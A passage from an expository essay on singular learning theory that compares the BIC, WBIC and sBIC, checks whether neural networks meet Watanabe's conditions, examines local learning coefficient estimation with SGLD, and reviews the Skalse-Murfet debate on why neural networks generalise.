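| All features independent | (f + 1)/2 | 5.5 |

"Asymptotic Model Selection for Naive Bayesian Networks" assumes, as Schwarz did, that the sample averages stay fixed as the data grow. It also assumes that the prior density is bounded and stays away from zero, and that every combination of features occurs in the data. With ten independent features and 1,000 observations, the paper's penalty is 38.0, while the BIC's is 72.5.

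With only two features, λ is 3/2 whether or not they are independent, but independence raises the multiplicity from 1 to 3. Half the identifiable dimension is also 3/2, so it gives the right coefficient of log n. When the features are independent, it omits the term −2 log log n, which lowers the free energy by 3.9 at 1,000 observations.

Rusakov and Geiger argue that an analyst choosing between models cannot simply remove the singular points and use the BIC for the rest, even though a smooth prior on the full model's parameters gives zero probability to the features being exactly independent. Suppose one candidate model has all the links between the class and the features, and the other has none. An analyst who gives the second model a positive prior probability also gives exact independence a positive probability. If the features are independent, the sample will fall very close to the singular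 points of the first model. Random variation will usually keep it from landing exactly on them, but the BIC's penalty still has a large error that close to them.

### A penalty that depends on the truth

In a model that is regular at every parameter value, λ is d/2 whichever of the model's distributions is the truth. Agreement with the BIC therefore cannot test how λ changes with the truth. For reduced rank regression with five outputs, three inputs and a fitted rank of 3, Drton and Plummer list λ as 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5 when the true rank is 0, 1, 2 and 3, respectively.

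This dependence makes λ hard to use for choosing a rank, because calculating the penalty requires knowing the true rank. Estimating the matrix and then looking up its λ doesn't help. λ jumps at singular truths, and an estimated matrix almost never has exactly the lower rank, so the analyst would nearly always get the highest value. Averaging λ over the posterior within one model also fails, because the posterior gives lower-rank matrices zero probability. The result is again the BIC, with the identifiable dimension as its parameter count.

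Drton and Plummer's criterion, the singular BIC or sBIC, gives the smaller models positive weight. We can see how it works by comparing a single normal distribution that has an unknown mean with the mixture of two normals from the first section. Let L₁ be the BIC approximation to the single normal's marginal likelihood. For the mixture there are two approximations: L₂₁, with λ = ¾, which is right if the truth is a single normal, and L₂₂, with λ = 3/2, which is right if it is a real mixture. The sBIC approximation L₂ is a weighted average of these,

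L₂ = (L₁L₂₁ + L₂L₂₂)/(L₁ + L₂).

The weights are the approximate posterior probabilities of the two models, assuming equal prior probabilities. Since L₂ is on both sides, the equation is quadratic and has exactly one positive solution. With more models, Drton and Plummer solve one such equation for each, starting with the smallest model.

With 100 observations, if the mixture improves the maximum log-likelihood by 1, sBIC in effect applies a penalty of 3.88, close to ¾ log n = 3.45. If the improvement is 10, the penalty rises to 6.79, close to the BIC's 6.91. In a regular model, the approximations that sBIC averages are identical, so their weights make no difference and sBIC equals the BIC exactly.

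Drton and Plummer tested sBIC on reduced rank regression with 10 outputs, 15 inputs and a true rank of 5, running 200 simulations at each sample size. At n = 300, sBIC chose rank 5 in the vast majority of simulations, while the BIC chose rank 3 or 4 in nearly all 200. At n = 1,000, each criterion chose the wrong rank only twice. WBIC's choices were more variable, but Drton and Plummer used a default prior and say that tuning it would probably help. The problem was also harder than Watanabe's, in which leaving out the third rank ruined the fit.

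The BIC makes errors at n = 300 because the true matrix, although it has rank 5, is close to one of rank 4. Its smallest nonzero singular value is 0.4. The BIC's penalty is still asymptotically correct, since λ is half the identifiable dimension when the fitted and true ranks are both 5. The fifth component improves the expected log-likelihood by ½ · 300 · 0.4² = 24, and fitting noise adds somewhat less than that. But the BIC's penalty increases by 8 log 300 = 45.6 from rank 4 to rank 5. If the true rank were 4, λ would increase by only 3, and the penalty by 17.1. sBIC gives this possibility some weight, so it can accept the fifth component at a much smaller sample size. A truth near a singular one can therefore make the BIC fail at realistic sample sizes, even when its penalty is asymptotically correct.

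A more direct test compares the criteria with posterior probabilities estimated by simulation. Drton and Plummer did this for factor analysis, which explains correlations among variables by a few unobserved factors. Their data were 143 observations of changes in six exchange rates. Other statisticians had earlier used simulation to estimate the probabilities of two and three factors, and got 0.88 and 0.12 under one prior and 0.98 and 0.02 under another. The sBIC probabilities were closer to these than the BIC's, which favoured two factors too strongly. The same was true in subsamples of 25 to 100 observations. But the two priors imply odds of about 7 to 1 and 49 to 1 in favour of two factors. Both sets of odds come from the same data, so a criterion that uses the prior only through λ can't reproduce both.

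### A comparison at a regular and a singular truth

*Differentiable Causal Discovery* (2026) compares the BIC and WBIC on one model under two true parameter settings, one regular and one singular. The model describes linear causal relations among five variables, with hidden common causes linking four pairs of them. Deleting one of those links leaves the distribution of the data unchanged when a certain coefficient is −½, but changes it when the coefficient is +½. The simulations used 1,000 observations and 30 replicates. The published BIC values appear to be on the doubled scale, so the following table halves them.

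| Truth | Model | BIC | WBIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | All links | 8,112.3 | 8,017.6 |
| Regular | One link deleted | 8,279.0 | 8,282.2 |
| Singular | All links | 8,014.7 | 8,012.9 |
| Singular | One link deleted | 8,011.8 | 8,013.9 |

At the regular truth, both criteria strongly favor the model with all the links. At the singular truth, the BIC favors the smaller model by 2.9, while WBIC favors the larger one by 1.0. The paper treats the BIC's choice as a failure because it discards a link in the graph that generated the data. But both models contain the true distribution at that point, and there is no reason for a criterion that chooses among distributions to keep a link that doesn't affect the distribution.

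WBIC's lead of 1.0 may also be chance. Each score has a standard deviation of about 56. The two scores presumably rise and fall together from sample to sample, but the paper doesn't give the standard deviation of their difference. It also doesn't calculate λ for either model, so the result can't be compared with a theoretical value. Its proof that WBIC finds the right graph assumes that the true graph has the smallest λ among the correct ones.

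The regular case is a useful check on the computation. Watanabe's Theorem 5 implies that WBIC and the BIC should nearly coincide at a regular truth. They differ by 3 for the model with a deleted link, but by 95 for the model with all the links. Such a large gap suggests a numerical problem, perhaps an optimiser that stopped before reaching the maximum likelihood estimate.

### Competition between regions

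The local learning coefficient can also vary within a single model for a single true distribution, and the smallest value then determines the penalty.

The rank-6 fit in Watanabe's experiment illustrates this. The product BA can have rank 3 only if the ranks of A and B add up to at most 9. The optimal parameters form four overlapping pieces, on which A typically has rank 3, 4, 5 or 6 and B has the rank that brings the total to 9. The optimal set is smooth at a typical point of each piece, so half the Hessian's rank gives the correct local coefficient there. The four coefficients are 18, 17, 17 and 18, and the smallest, 17, is the theoretical λ. The two pieces with coefficient 17 intersect, so m is 2.

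When the features are independent, a two-class naive Bayes network can explain the data in two ways. Both classes may be common but have identical feature probabilities, or one class may be empty, in which case its feature probabilities don't matter.

Near parameters of the first kind, the f overall feature probabilities each contribute ½ to the exponent, for a total of f/2. The rest of the exponent comes from correlations between pairs of features. The correlation between features i and j is proportional to u_i u_j, where u_i is the difference between the two classes in the probability of feature i, so the correlations add a term like the sum of u_i²u_j² over all pairs to the divergence. Rusakov and Geiger show by blowing up the origin that this sum has exponent f/4 when f is at least 3, which brings the total exponent to 3f/4.

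When one class is empty, the divergence typically curves in f + 1 directions, one for each of the other class's f probabilities and one for the size of the empty class, so λ is (f + 1)/2. With ten features, λ is 5.5 in this region and 7.5 in the first, so the posterior weight of the first region relative to this one shrinks like 1/n². At 1,000 observations that factor is one in a million, up to a constant, even though both regions contain parameters that fit equally well. When a regular model has several equivalent optima, they all have the same λ, so their relative weights don't depend on n in this way.

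Regions can also compete when they don't fit equally well. Suppose the best parameter in a simple region has an expected loss higher by δ than the best parameter in a complex region, but the simple region's local learning coefficient is lower by Δλ. Applying the free energy formula to each region separately, and ignoring the bounded terms and the log log terms, the simple region has the lower free energy as long as nδ is less than Δλ log n. The crossover is at

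nδ = Δλ log n.

With δ = 0.01 and Δλ = 2, this becomes n = 200 log n, which gives n ≈ 1,460. At 100 data points, the simple region's free energy is lower by 2 log 100 − 1 = 8.2, which corresponds to posterior odds of about 3,700 to 1 in its favor. At 1,000 data points, the odds fall to 45 to 1. At 10,000, the complex region's free energy is lower by 81.6, and the simple region has almost no posterior mass.

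In a real sample, the crossover could come much earlier or later. If the complex region contains the true distribution and the two distributions are close, the log-likelihood ratio of a single observation has a variance of about 2δ. At 1,460 data points, the total log-likelihood ratio has a standard deviation of 5.4. Near the crossover, each new observation changes the free energy difference by only 0.0086 on average, so noise of this size can shift the crossover by about 600 data points. The bounded terms can also shift it.

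A regular model can have a similar crossover if it has two separate minima of the expected loss, each with a positive definite Hessian. Both have a local coefficient of d/2, so Δλ is zero and the log n terms cancel. But if the Hessian's determinant is 100 times smaller at the worse minimum, the peak there is wider, which gives it an advantage of ½ log 100, or about 2.3. With δ = 0.01 and equal prior densities, the worse minimum has more posterior weight until about 230 data points. Its advantage stays at 2.3 at any sample size, whereas the simple region's advantage in the singular case, 2 log n, keeps growing.

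## Whether neural networks meet the theorem's conditions

Watanabe proves the free energy theorem under several conditions. The observations must be independent. The parameter set must be closed and bounded, with a boundary defined by analytic functions. The log-likelihood ratio between the best distribution and the model p(x|w) must vary analytically with w, and its variance must satisfy a bound near the optimal parameters. All optimal parameters must describe the same distribution, and the number of parameters must stay fixed as n grows. Neural networks violate some of these conditions, and people disagree about how much that matters. Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem gives the same result as the BIC unless the true distribution is singular for the model. The theorem also describes a Bayesian posterior, whereas engineers train networks by gradient descent.

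### Truths that make a network singular

The same neural network can be regular for one true function and singular for another, although people often call neural networks singular without qualification. *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons* gives the exact condition for networks with one hidden layer of logistic units, and Fukumizu published the full proof in 1996. The Fisher information matrix is singular if and only if a hidden unit is redundant. A unit is redundant if its incoming weights are all zero, its outgoing weights are all zero, or its incoming weights and bias match another unit's, up to a reversal of sign.

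The matrix is singular only if some linear combination of the derivatives of the network's output with respect to its parameters, with coefficients that aren't all zero, is zero at every input. Fukumizu's proof extends these derivatives to complex inputs, where a logistic unit becomes infinite at points that depend on its incoming weights and bias. Two units that aren't copies of each other become infinite at different sets of points, so the infinities can't all cancel unless every coefficient is zero.

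Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, point out that a linear change of parameters turns logistic networks into tanh networks, so results for one carry over to the other. They also use an older result that two networks without redundant units compute the same function only if they differ by reordering units and reversing signs. So if the true function is a tanh network that needs all its hidden units, the optimal parameters are isolated points with positive definite Hessians. λ is therefore d/2, under the usual conditions on the boundary and the prior.

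One simple network has a single hidden unit and computes a·tanh(bx). If the true function is tanh(x), the best parameters are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and λ is 1. If the true function is zero, the best parameters form a cross, as they did for K = a²b², so λ is ½ and m is 2. With a million observations, the penalty is 13.8 in the first case and 4.3 in the second, ignoring bounded terms.

Parameters with a redundant tanh unit have measure zero, so a draw from a smooth prior has zero probability of hitting one. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob bases an objection to using singular learning theory (SLT) on a similar fact about loss functions. A small discrepancy between a network's actual loss and an idealised singular loss will usually make the Hessian positive definite, and the theorem then gives the same answer as the BIC.

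Farrugia-Roberts (2023) argues in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* that although redundant parameters have measure zero, learning doesn't pick parameters at random and may favour redundant ones because they implement simpler functions. But the theorem gives a λ below d/2 only if the best approximation to the truth is redundant. Real data are unlikely to come from a small tanh network, and when the truth is outside the model, an extra unit can usually improve the fit a little, in which case the best network needs all its units. Fukumizu's theorem doesn't settle whether such a case is regular, because J no longer equals the Fisher information, but there is no general reason to expect a degenerate Hessian.

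Some architectures are singular whatever the true distribution is. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. In a network with one hidden layer, 100 inputs and 100 outputs, each hidden unit has 201 parameters, and this rescaling makes one of them redundant, which lowers λ by only about half a per cent. Vaintrob accepts corrections of this kind but considers them small compared with the effects measured in experiments.

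A best parameter may not exist. Bioli and colleagues cite results showing that a sequence of networks can converge to a function outside the model while its parameters grow without limit. For example, the difference between tanh((1 + δ)x) and tanh(x), divided by δ, tends to x/cosh²(x) as δ goes to zero. Two tanh units can approximate this function as closely as we like, but only with ever larger outgoing weights. Watanabe's condition that the parameter set is bounded prevents this growth, but the optimum is then at the boundary, where Lemma 3 doesn't apply.

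### ReLU networks and analyticity

Hironaka's theorem requires K to be analytic, and a ReLU network's K may not be. Suppose a network has a single unit that outputs x − c when x is greater than c and zero otherwise. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, let the noise have variance 1, and let the true c be ½. With δ = c − ½, averaging over the inputs gives

K = δ²/4 − δ³/3 for δ ≥ 0, and K = δ²/4 − δ³/6 for δ < 0.

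The third derivative jumps from −1 to −2 at δ = 0, so K isn't analytic there. But close to the optimum K lies between two multiples of δ², so λ is still ½. More generally, if the kinks divide the parameter set into finitely many pieces, and K on each piece extends analytically past the piece's boundary, we can apply Hironaka's theorem to each piece and add the volumes.

The sampling noise needs a separate argument. Watanabe's condition concerns the log-likelihood ratio of individual observations, treated as a function of x that varies with w. In the example, the derivative of this function with respect to c jumps at x = c. Changing c moves the jump, so the ratio fails the condition at every c, not only at the optimum. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* avoids the condition by assuming instead that large values of the loss are rare enough, which lets it relate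 the loss on the sample to the expected loss from both sides. Its applications include ReLU networks, but it derives an upper bound on the average excess loss under the posterior, so it doesn't extend the full free energy expansion to them.

### Truths outside the model

The variance condition, called relatively finite variance, is harder to dismiss. It requires the log-likelihood ratio f = log(p(x|w0)/p(x|w)) to have a standard deviation of at most order √K near the optimal parameters. Watanabe notes that the condition holds if the truth is realizable or regular, as do Takio and Suzuki (2025) in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*. It can fail if the truth is neither, which may be the case for a large network trained on real data.

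Suppose each observation is a pair of independent measurements with variance 1, and the model gives them means w and w²/2. If the true means are 0 and 1, the best parameter is w0 = 0 and K = w⁴/8, so the volume exponent is ¼. For small w, the standard deviation of f is about |w|, which is much larger than √K. Moving w away from zero to fit sampling noise therefore improves the fit by about 0.79n^(1/3) on average, where n is the number of observations. At a million observations, this improvement is 79, whereas ¼ log n is 3.5. If we measure the fit at ŵ instead of w0, the penalty is ⅓ log n, compared with ¼ log n in the singular theory and ½ log n in the BIC.

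This example requires the second true mean to be exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. If it is slightly less than 1, the case is regular. If it is slightly greater, two best parameters, w and −w, describe different distributions. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*, Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) studied cases of this last kind and showed that the average free energy gains a term −μ√n, where μ is positive when the best distributions differ.

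The paper's example is a network with one logistic unit, fitted to a symmetrical function that rises from 0 to 1, stays flat and then falls back to 0. The unit can match either the rise or the fall equally well. The example's parameters give a μ of about 0.17. At a million observations, this lowers the average free energy by about 170, while the penalty for two parameters is only 13.8.

The new term comes from the fit rather than the penalty, and it disappears if we measure the fit at whichever of the best distributions suits the sample better. Exact ties between these distributions also require some symmetry in the data. Different parameters that give the network the same function don't cause either problem, because f is zero between them.

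### Dependent observations

The words of a text depend on one another, so a language model's training data aren't independent draws. The usual remedy is to treat each document as one observation. For a trillion words in a billion documents, n is a billion rather than a trillion, and log n is 20.7 rather than 27.6. The definition of λ doesn't change, since it uses only the expected loss and the prior.

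Documents can also depend on one another, for example when some are copies of others. Suppose every document appears k times and an analyst counts the copies as separate observations. In a regular model that contains the truth, ŵ then improves on w0 by kd/2 on average instead of d/2, because copying repeats the noise along with the signal. If k is fixed, the coefficient of log n is still λ, but the bounded term is larger. Cavanaugh and Neath's derivation of the BIC covers some kinds of dependence. Watanabe's proof would need a similar extension, including control of the noise near singular points.

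### A million parameters and a million observations

The theorem lets n grow while d stays fixed, and its bounded term can depend on d in any way. In a regular model we know what that term contains. If d and n are both one million, the penalty (d/2) log n is 6.9 million, and the term (d/2) log 2π, which Schwarz dropped, is 0.9 million. A standard normal prior on every parameter would cancel the 2π term but leave ½ log det J. If the eigenvalues of J had a geometric mean of 0.001, this term would lower the free energy by 3.5 million, half the penalty.

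The Laplace approximation can also fail. Suppose K = ½|w|² + ¼|w|⁴, where |w| is the length of the parameter vector. This case is regular, and J is the identity matrix. The approximation ignores the second term, which adds about d²/(4n) to the free energy when n is much larger than d². With 1,000 parameters, the error is 0.25 at a million observations, 2.5 at 100,000, and about 145 at 1,000. In this example, n must be large compared with d², not just with d. Under the same condition, a network with a million parameters would need far more than a trillion observations.

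Small eigenvalues make matters worse. Suppose a loss is exactly quadratic and its Hessian has the eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, down to 1/d², with d equal to a million. If the prior is standard normal around w0, the penalty without sampling noise is

½ Σ log(1 + n/i²),

where i runs from 1 to d. An eigenvalue much smaller than 1/n contributes almost nothing, because the data can't yet narrow the distribution in that direction. At a million observations the penalty is about 1,570, compared with the BIC's 6.9 million. It rises at a rate of 785 for each unit of log n, although λ is 500,000. That rate keeps growing roughly in proportion to √n, and even at a trillion observations it is only about 390,000.

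This model is regular, but estimating its complexity at a million observations would give far fewer effective parameters than d. A low estimate therefore isn't evidence of a singularity. The volume argument still works, but at the relevant scale the volume doesn't shrink as a fixed power of the tolerance, so no single λ describes how it shrinks.

*PAC-Bayes Bounds* starts from this volume integral at finite n and notes that earlier results for fixed d don't directly apply to networks with more parameters than observations. It calculates the integral or an upper bound on it for each application. This approach is a better basis for claims about large networks than the limit theorem, though an upper bound can't show how close the free energy is to λ log n.

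### Nearly singular models

The same reasoning gives the best reply to the objection that singular truths have measure zero. Let K = w⁴ + hw², with a small positive h and a uniform prior on the interval from −1 to 1. The Hessian at w = 0 is 2h, so the case is regular and λ is ½. But the quadratic term is larger than the quartic term only when w² is below h, where K is less than 2h². Differences that small are undetectable until n passes about 1/h². Before then, the penalty grows almost as it would for K = w⁴, with λ = ¼.

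For h = 0.01, the changeover is at about 10,000 observations. The table gives the increase in −log Z(n) for each unit of log n:

| Observations | Rate of growth |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 |

A model can therefore show singular behaviour at realistic sample sizes even when the truth isn't exactly singular. A nearby singular model can predict the penalty over a long range of n, even though the theorem gives d/2 for the actual truth.

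Vaintrob accepts that this can happen but doubts that it does in the networks people care about. A singular approximation works if there is a clear gap between the small quantities we set to zero and the large ones we keep. In the table's example, n must be large enough for the quartic term to matter and small enough for the quadratic term not to. In the worst case, the number of observations needed to guarantee the theorem's prediction is exponential in some power of the parameter count, so Vaintrob calls the prediction "true but boring" for realistic models. Vaintrob concedes that worst-case bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, and therefore relies on two examples.

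One example is a network that learns modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Vaintrob cites an analysis in which each hidden unit's weights behave, to first order, like a random draw from a fixed distribution. The network is accurate because the errors of its many units average out. The free energy then depends mainly on an integral over that distribution, not on the neighbourhood of any singular point, and the free energy's leading coefficient needn't be rational, though λ must be.

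The other example is low-rank adaptation, which fine-tunes a large network by learning a product of two narrow matrices. Vaintrob treats it as approximating a matrix whose singular values fall off gradually, as i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Such a sequence has no natural cutoff, because if we set the values beyond some point to zero, the ones just before it are too small to count as clearly nonzero. Vaintrob reports that the resulting prediction gets even the power of n wrong. Similarly, in the quadratic example with eigenvalues 1/i², the penalty grows like √n instead of log n. By contrast, Ferry and colleagues calculate λ for low-rank adaptation assuming that the model can represent the truth exactly.

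The essay omits much of the mathematics behind the matrix example, and two cases aren't enough to establish how common such failures are. But its examples mean that anyone who explains a network's behaviour by a particular singularity needs to show that the explanation holds at the relevant n, for example by predicting how the free energy changes with n or with temperature. Vaintrob still regards the experiments as useful measurements of thermodynamic quantities that don't depend on a singular approximation.

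### Posterior sampling and gradient descent

Training a network usually produces one parameter vector, whereas the free energy describes an average over all possible parameter vectors. Vaintrob is willing to treat learning as approximately Bayesian, but even a two-parameter example shows how much the results of training and Bayesian averaging can differ.

Suppose gradient descent on the earlier example, K = a²b², starts from a random point with a and b between 0 and 1. If the steps are very small, a² − b² stays constant, because both squares decrease at the same rate. Descent from (0.8, 0.3) therefore ends near (0.74, 0), and it reaches the centre of the cross only if a and b start out equal. The chance that both final coordinates are below 0.1 is about 3.5 per cent. But at a million observations, ignoring sampling noise, 42 per cent of the posterior mass is in that corner, because parameters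 with K near zero are more plentiful there.

In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. The noise in these estimates can move parameters along a valley after the loss has stopped falling, and perhaps towards wider regions. But the noise depends on the batch and the learning rate, and it needn't reproduce the posterior. The free energy formula can therefore show which regions a Bayesian would favour, but not that training finds them.

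### The local learning coefficient estimator

The local learning coefficient (LLC) avoids part of this problem, since it describes the loss around a given parameter w*, however training found it. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it from

λ̂ = nβ(E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

The average is over a distribution proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)|w − w*|²). This is WBIC's flattened posterior with an extra term that keeps w close to w*, and a larger γ keeps it closer. WBIC is approximately nL_n(w*) + λ log n, so subtracting nL_n(w*) and dividing by log n leaves λ. The estimate is high if small random changes to the parameters raise the loss a lot.

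For a quadratic loss we can check the estimator by hand. The distribution is normal, with precision nβj + γ in a direction with curvature j, so

λ̂ = ½ Σ nβj/(nβj + γ),

where the sum is over the eigenvalues of the Hessian. If γ is small compared with every nβj, each direction contributes ½ and the total is d/2. Any other answer means that something is wrong with the sampler or its settings. The formula also shows which directions the estimator misses. When nβj equals γ, the contribution is only ¼, and flatter directions contribute less.

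Lau and colleagues sample with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the parameters down the gradient estimated from a small batch of data, then adds normal noise whose variance is the step size ε. Even with exact gradients, a finite step size makes the sampled distribution too wide. In the quadratic case, its variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εA/4), where A is the precision nβj + γ, and the sampler diverges if εA reaches 4.

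*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers (2025)* used nβ = 30, ε = 0.00005 and γ = 0.01 for small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. With these settings and exact gradients, a direction with curvature 100 would contribute 0.52, and one with curvature 1,000 would contribute 0.80. The sampler would diverge at curvatures above about 2,670. A direction with curvature 0.0003 would contribute only about half of what it should. The settings came from a sweep over ε and nβ on a few training runs, with loss plots to check that the sampler had settled.

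The choice of nβ also determines the scale of what the estimator measures. With β = 1/log n, nβ would be 30 when n is about 150. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients (2025)* explains that researchers depart from 1/log n because SGLD behaves better at other temperatures. It cites Watanabe's Theorem 4, which allows β to be any fixed multiple of 1/log n. The multiple makes no difference in the limit, but it can in a real network. Ignoring sampling noise and the localising term, for K = w⁴ + 0.01w², whose true λ is ½, the estimator would return 0.44 at a million observations with β = 1/log n, and 0.26 with nβ = 30.

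Ferry and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. At finite n, the average loss needn't be linear in 1/β, especially in deep networks, so estimates depend on the temperatures chosen. Their estimator corrects for the curvature by fitting a quadratic in 1/β over several temperatures. This should help when the curve bends gently, but no correction can recover structure on scales that none of the temperatures resolve.

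### Tests against known coefficients

Takio and Suzuki compared three estimators of the global learning coefficient λ on one regular and one singular model. The regular model was a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, for which λ is 1. The singular one was a mixture of two Poisson distributions fitted to data from a single Poisson distribution, for which λ is ¾. Their own estimator replaces the loss at the optimum with the loss of the averaged prediction on the training data. They report that it had less bias and variance than Watanabe's two-temperature method and Imai's variance method. The proven error bounds for all three are of order 1/√(log n), which shrinks so slowly that halving it takes an increase from a thousand observations to a trillion.

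Larger tests use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in turn and have no activation functions. Miki Aoyagi's formula gives their learning coefficients. Lau and colleagues tested SGLD on such networks with up to 100 million parameters and reported that its estimates were accurate.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale (2024)* compared SGLD with a sampler that accepts or rejects each step to correct for the finite step size. The two gave similar estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 observations, so SGLD's small batches and lack of correction had little effect on the estimates in that experiment. SGLD was also much faster on the larger datasets.

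*From Global to Local (2025)* turned deep linear networks into a benchmark for samplers, with four sizes from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. At these sizes it used special parameter settings whose coefficients are practical to compute. Computing the exact coefficient for generic settings requires solving a series of optimisation problems over whole numbers, which limited those tests to about 10,000 parameters. Versions of SGLD that adjust the step size for each parameter, based on the RMSProp and Adam training algorithms, gave the best estimates. The quadratic case suggests why, since a single step size can be too large for steep directions and too small to explore flat ones in a reasonable time.

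These results are good evidence that the samplers can recover a singular coefficient in a model the size of a real network. But a deep linear network has a polynomial loss, and the tests use a truth that the network can represent exactly, so they avoid most of the difficulties above. The results don't show that an estimate in a ReLU network or a transformer is close to the theoretical λ, because nobody knows that value for those networks.

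In larger networks, researchers can test whether the LLC estimate changes in an informative way. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each update into the next) led to lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached a training loss near zero, so the estimate distinguished networks whose training losses were almost the same.

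The experiment also shows that gradient descent wasn't sampling from one fixed posterior in every run. The posterior depends on the data, the model and the prior, not on the learning rate or batch size, yet changing these settings changed the trained network's LLC. Noisier training did lead to regions with lower LLCs, which a Bayesian posterior would also favour among regions that fit equally well, so the result is still encouraging for the theory.

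## Whether a penalty below the BIC's explains why neural networks generalise

A model generalises if it predicts new data nearly as well as its training data. Neural networks often do this with more parameters than training examples, which is hard to reconcile with the BIC. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joar Skalse gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters and 50,000 training images of handwritten digits. The BIC's penalty for this network is 250,000 log 50,000, or about 2.7 million. Giving each of the ten digits a probability of one tenth takes no parameters and has a total loss of 50,000 log 10, or about 115,000, on the 50,000 labels. So blind guessing scores better under the BIC than a network that gets every label right with certainty.

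Liam Carroll, Jesse Hoogland and others who have introduced singular learning theory to people working on AI safety argue that it removes this conflict. The BIC penalises every parameter, but the correct penalty for a singular model is λ log n, and λ is below d/2 if the prior is positive at the optimum and the optimum is in the interior. A network with a huge number of parameters can therefore have a modest penalty. In the digits example, a network that predicts every label with certainty would beat guessing if its λ were below about 10,600, ignoring the smaller terms.

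### From the penalty to the prediction error

A low penalty means a high marginal likelihood, which isn't the same thing as good predictions, but the two are closely related. A Bayesian predicts the next observation by averaging p(x|w) over the posterior. The probability this average gives to X_{n+1} is exactly the ratio of two marginal likelihoods, the one for n + 1 observations divided by the one for n. Its negative logarithm, which is the loss on the new observation, is therefore F_{n+1} − F_n. If the expected free energy grows like nL(w0) + λ log n, the expected loss on the next observation should be about

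L(w0) + λ(log(n + 1) − log n) ≈ L(w0) + λ/n.

This is only a heuristic, because a bounded term can still change by more than 1/n from one observation to the next. *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2010) states the result as a theorem under essentially the same conditions as the free energy formula. The expected loss exceeds L(w0) by λ/n, plus an error that shrinks faster than 1/n. If the model contains the truth, this excess is the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth to the prediction. In a regular model, its leading term is d/(2n).

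If a coin lands heads h times in n tosses, a uniform prior gives a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads. For a fair coin and n = 100, the expected divergence of this prediction from the truth is 0.0049, which is close to d/(2n) = 0.0050.

Watanabe also tested a singular case, a network with three inputs, three outputs and three tanh units, which has 18 parameters. The true function needed only one unit. Over 100 datasets of 200 observations, the average prediction error was 0.0264, with a standard error of 0.0012. A regular model with 18 parameters would have an expected error of 0.045. The gap between the two is much too large to be chance. Watanabe estimated λ as 5.6, which gives an error of 0.028, close to the observed average, but this agreement isn't an independent test because the estimate comes from the same simulated errors.

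People don't usually average a neural network's predictions over a posterior. Drawing one parameter at random from the posterior and predicting with it is closer to what they do. The expected excess loss is then (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation, which Imai used to correct WBIC. Watanabe estimated ν to be 7.9.

| Model, with n = 200 | λ | ν | Averaged prediction | One random parameter |
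|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 18 parameters | 9 | 9 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| Three tanh units, one needed | 5.6 | 7.9 | 0.028 | 0.068 |
| One tanh unit, 6 parameters | 3 | 3 | 0.015 | 0.030 |

The last row is a regular model, the network with only the unit it needs. The two extra units add much less error than their 12 parameters would in a regular model, but they still nearly double the error. Skalse points out that adding parameters to a neural network typically makes it generalise better. The λ/n result can't explain this if the smaller network already contains the true distribution. If it doesn't, a larger network may reduce L(w0), but the gain comes from a better fit, not a lower penalty.

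Maximum likelihood can lose the advantage altogether. Watanabe says that its prediction loss in singular models is larger than the Bayesian loss, and often very large. In the earlier example of a wave fitted to pure noise, the maximum likelihood fit improves the log-likelihood of the sample by about 6. Because there is no real wave, the fit also raises the expected loss on each new observation by about 6/n, whereas the Bayesian excess tends to ½/n. The singularity therefore makes the Bayesian excess loss small, but gives maximum likelihood many more ways to overfit than a regular model with two parameters would.

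### Murfet's two puzzles

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies Watanabe's theory to neural networks, replied to Skalse by separating two questions. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all, when they are too complex by the BIC's version of Occam's razor. The second is why neural networks, out of all possible overparameterised models, generalise on the data people care about. Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering the first, apart from open questions about sample size, gradient descent and the variance condition. But he considers it far from answering the second, because researchers don't yet know what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, or what makes a dataset "natural".

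Skalse agreed that this was the substance of the criticism. He also accepted that overparameterised models can generalise, but did not find this mysterious. An ideal Bayesian would give some prior probability to every computable hypothesis, so having more parameters than observations is not a problem in itself.

A regular model can also have a penalty far below the BIC's. In the previous section's quadratic example with a million parameters, λ was exactly d/2, yet the penalty at a million observations was a tiny fraction of the BIC's. Singularities are therefore only one way for a large model to have a small penalty. One commenter on Skalse's post added that even polynomial regression, Skalse's example of a model that should overfit, can improve when higher powers are added beyond the point where it fits the training data perfectly.

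Murfet still claims some progress on why neural networks succeed. The expected loss with one random parameter is L(w0) + (λ + ν)/n, so the question becomes why L(w0), λ and ν are all low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this reframing was relevant and non-trivial, but thought another approach would get closer to the answer.

### Skalse's argument

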